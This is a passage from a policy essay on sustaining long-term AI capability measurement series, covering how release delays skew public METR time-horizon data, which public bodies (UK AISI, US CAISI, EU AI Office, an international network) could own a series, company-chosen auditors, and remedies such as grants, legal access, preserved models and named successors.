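METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so its chart leaves out models that companies use only internally. If the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, then with a doubling time of 3.6 months its horizon would be about 3.2 times as long. For a public model with a horizon of 40 hours, the internal model's would be about 127 hours.

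A constant delay between finishing and releasing a model makes the public series too low without affecting its growth rate, but a changing delay distorts both. Suppose the best internal model gains 20 index points a year, and companies usually release each model one month after finishing it. If they grow more cautious and the delay lengthens to seven months over the next year, the public series covers only six months of progress in that year and rises by 10 points. A regulator would see progress slow by half, even though it hadn't slowed inside the companies. If the delay then shrank back to one month over the following year, the public series would rise by 30 points, and a trigger based on the growth rate might fire even though internal progress hadn't sped up.

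Including unreleased models has already changed METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that the speed-up is visible only when they are included. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, and a permanent series could do the same for every company. If publishing scores immediately would reveal too much to competitors, the evaluator could record each score at once and publish it three months later, so that the public series would still eventually be complete.

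### Public bodies that could own a series

Four public bodies already do some of this work:

| Body | Main task | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Testing and research on serious AI risks | About £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
| US CAISI | Testing and standards, with a focus on national security | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
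| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with AI safety | Legal powers |
| International measurement network | Shared testing methods | No large budget of its own | Through its members |

AISI comes closest to running a series of its own. It has the most money and three years of results, and it is part of a ministry with rules for publishing statistics. But it can't force a company to give it access to a model. Its mandate can also change quickly, because the government created it without legislation. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. The US institute became CAISI in a similar change four months later. Either government could decide that a particular series no longer fits its institute's mandate.

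Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, ask for access to the source code, and fine a company that refuses. But the law provides for evaluations to check whether a company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It doesn't require the AI Office to run the same test on every new model for ten years, so the Commission would have to choose to use its powers that way.

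Nine countries and the EU formed the international network in November 2024 and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. The network doesn't yet have the resources to own a series, but it could agree on a common test. Each member would then run the test on the models it had access to, and a change of government in one country wouldn't end the series everywhere.

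### The auditors due by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will choose the auditors themselves. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

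These auditors may improve safety, but they are unlikely to produce a series. If each company picks its own auditor and method, nobody will be able to compare the six reports. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. A company that hires and pays its auditor can also replace one that it finds too strict. METR refuses company money to avoid this problem.

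Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Auditors check claims against a standard, but for the risk of losing control of AI there are no settled methods of measurement and few standardised claims to check. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence public so that the science can develop. Auditors could help if their contracts required them to publish a few figures for every model in the same format, such as training compute, completion date and score on a common test.

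### Which remedies would have worked

The histories above make it possible to ask which remedies would have prevented which failures:

| Remedy | Where it would have helped | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants | The gap at Mauna Loa in 1964 | Papers with Code, whose owner had plenty of money |
| Access by law | METR's late results and dependence on goodwill | The Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested models that anyone could download |
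| Preserved old models | METR's 2026 revision, which couldn't retest some older models | Models that companies never let evaluators test |
| A named successor | Papers with Code | A successor that also closes |

Grants are the easiest of these to arrange. A series that costs $3 million a year, as much as Epoch AI spent in total in 2024, would need $30 million over ten years. An endowment of $75 million that earned 4 percent a year after inflation could pay for it indefinitely. Governments could also charge AI companies a compulsory fee and pass the money to an evaluator that the companies don't choose. With either method, some of the money should be reserved for repeating old measurements, because donors and researchers tend to prefer new projects, as Keeling discovered.

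A law requiring companies to give access to their models would help most with a series that triggers legal duties. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A subpoena could reveal what the redacted parts contain, but it would happen only once, and a series needs access to each important model on the same terms. The law should also bar companies from redacting a model's score, the version of the test, and the date on which staff could first use the model. These are enough for a regulator to keep the series going, and they reveal little about how the company built the model.

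Preserving old models is relatively cheap, since a stored model takes up disk space but needs no chips until someone runs it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to let outside evaluators run them. A law could require companies to make a few reference models available for testing each year, with enough notice for someone to restore the software needed to run them.

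Naming a successor costs almost nothing. The organisation that runs a series can deposit its data, code and private tasks with a second body and give that body permission to continue the series if updates stop for, say, six months. EFF's data had a successor by luck, and that successor closed too, so the second body has to name a third. A national archive or statistics office that doesn't depend on the same donors should hold at least one copy.
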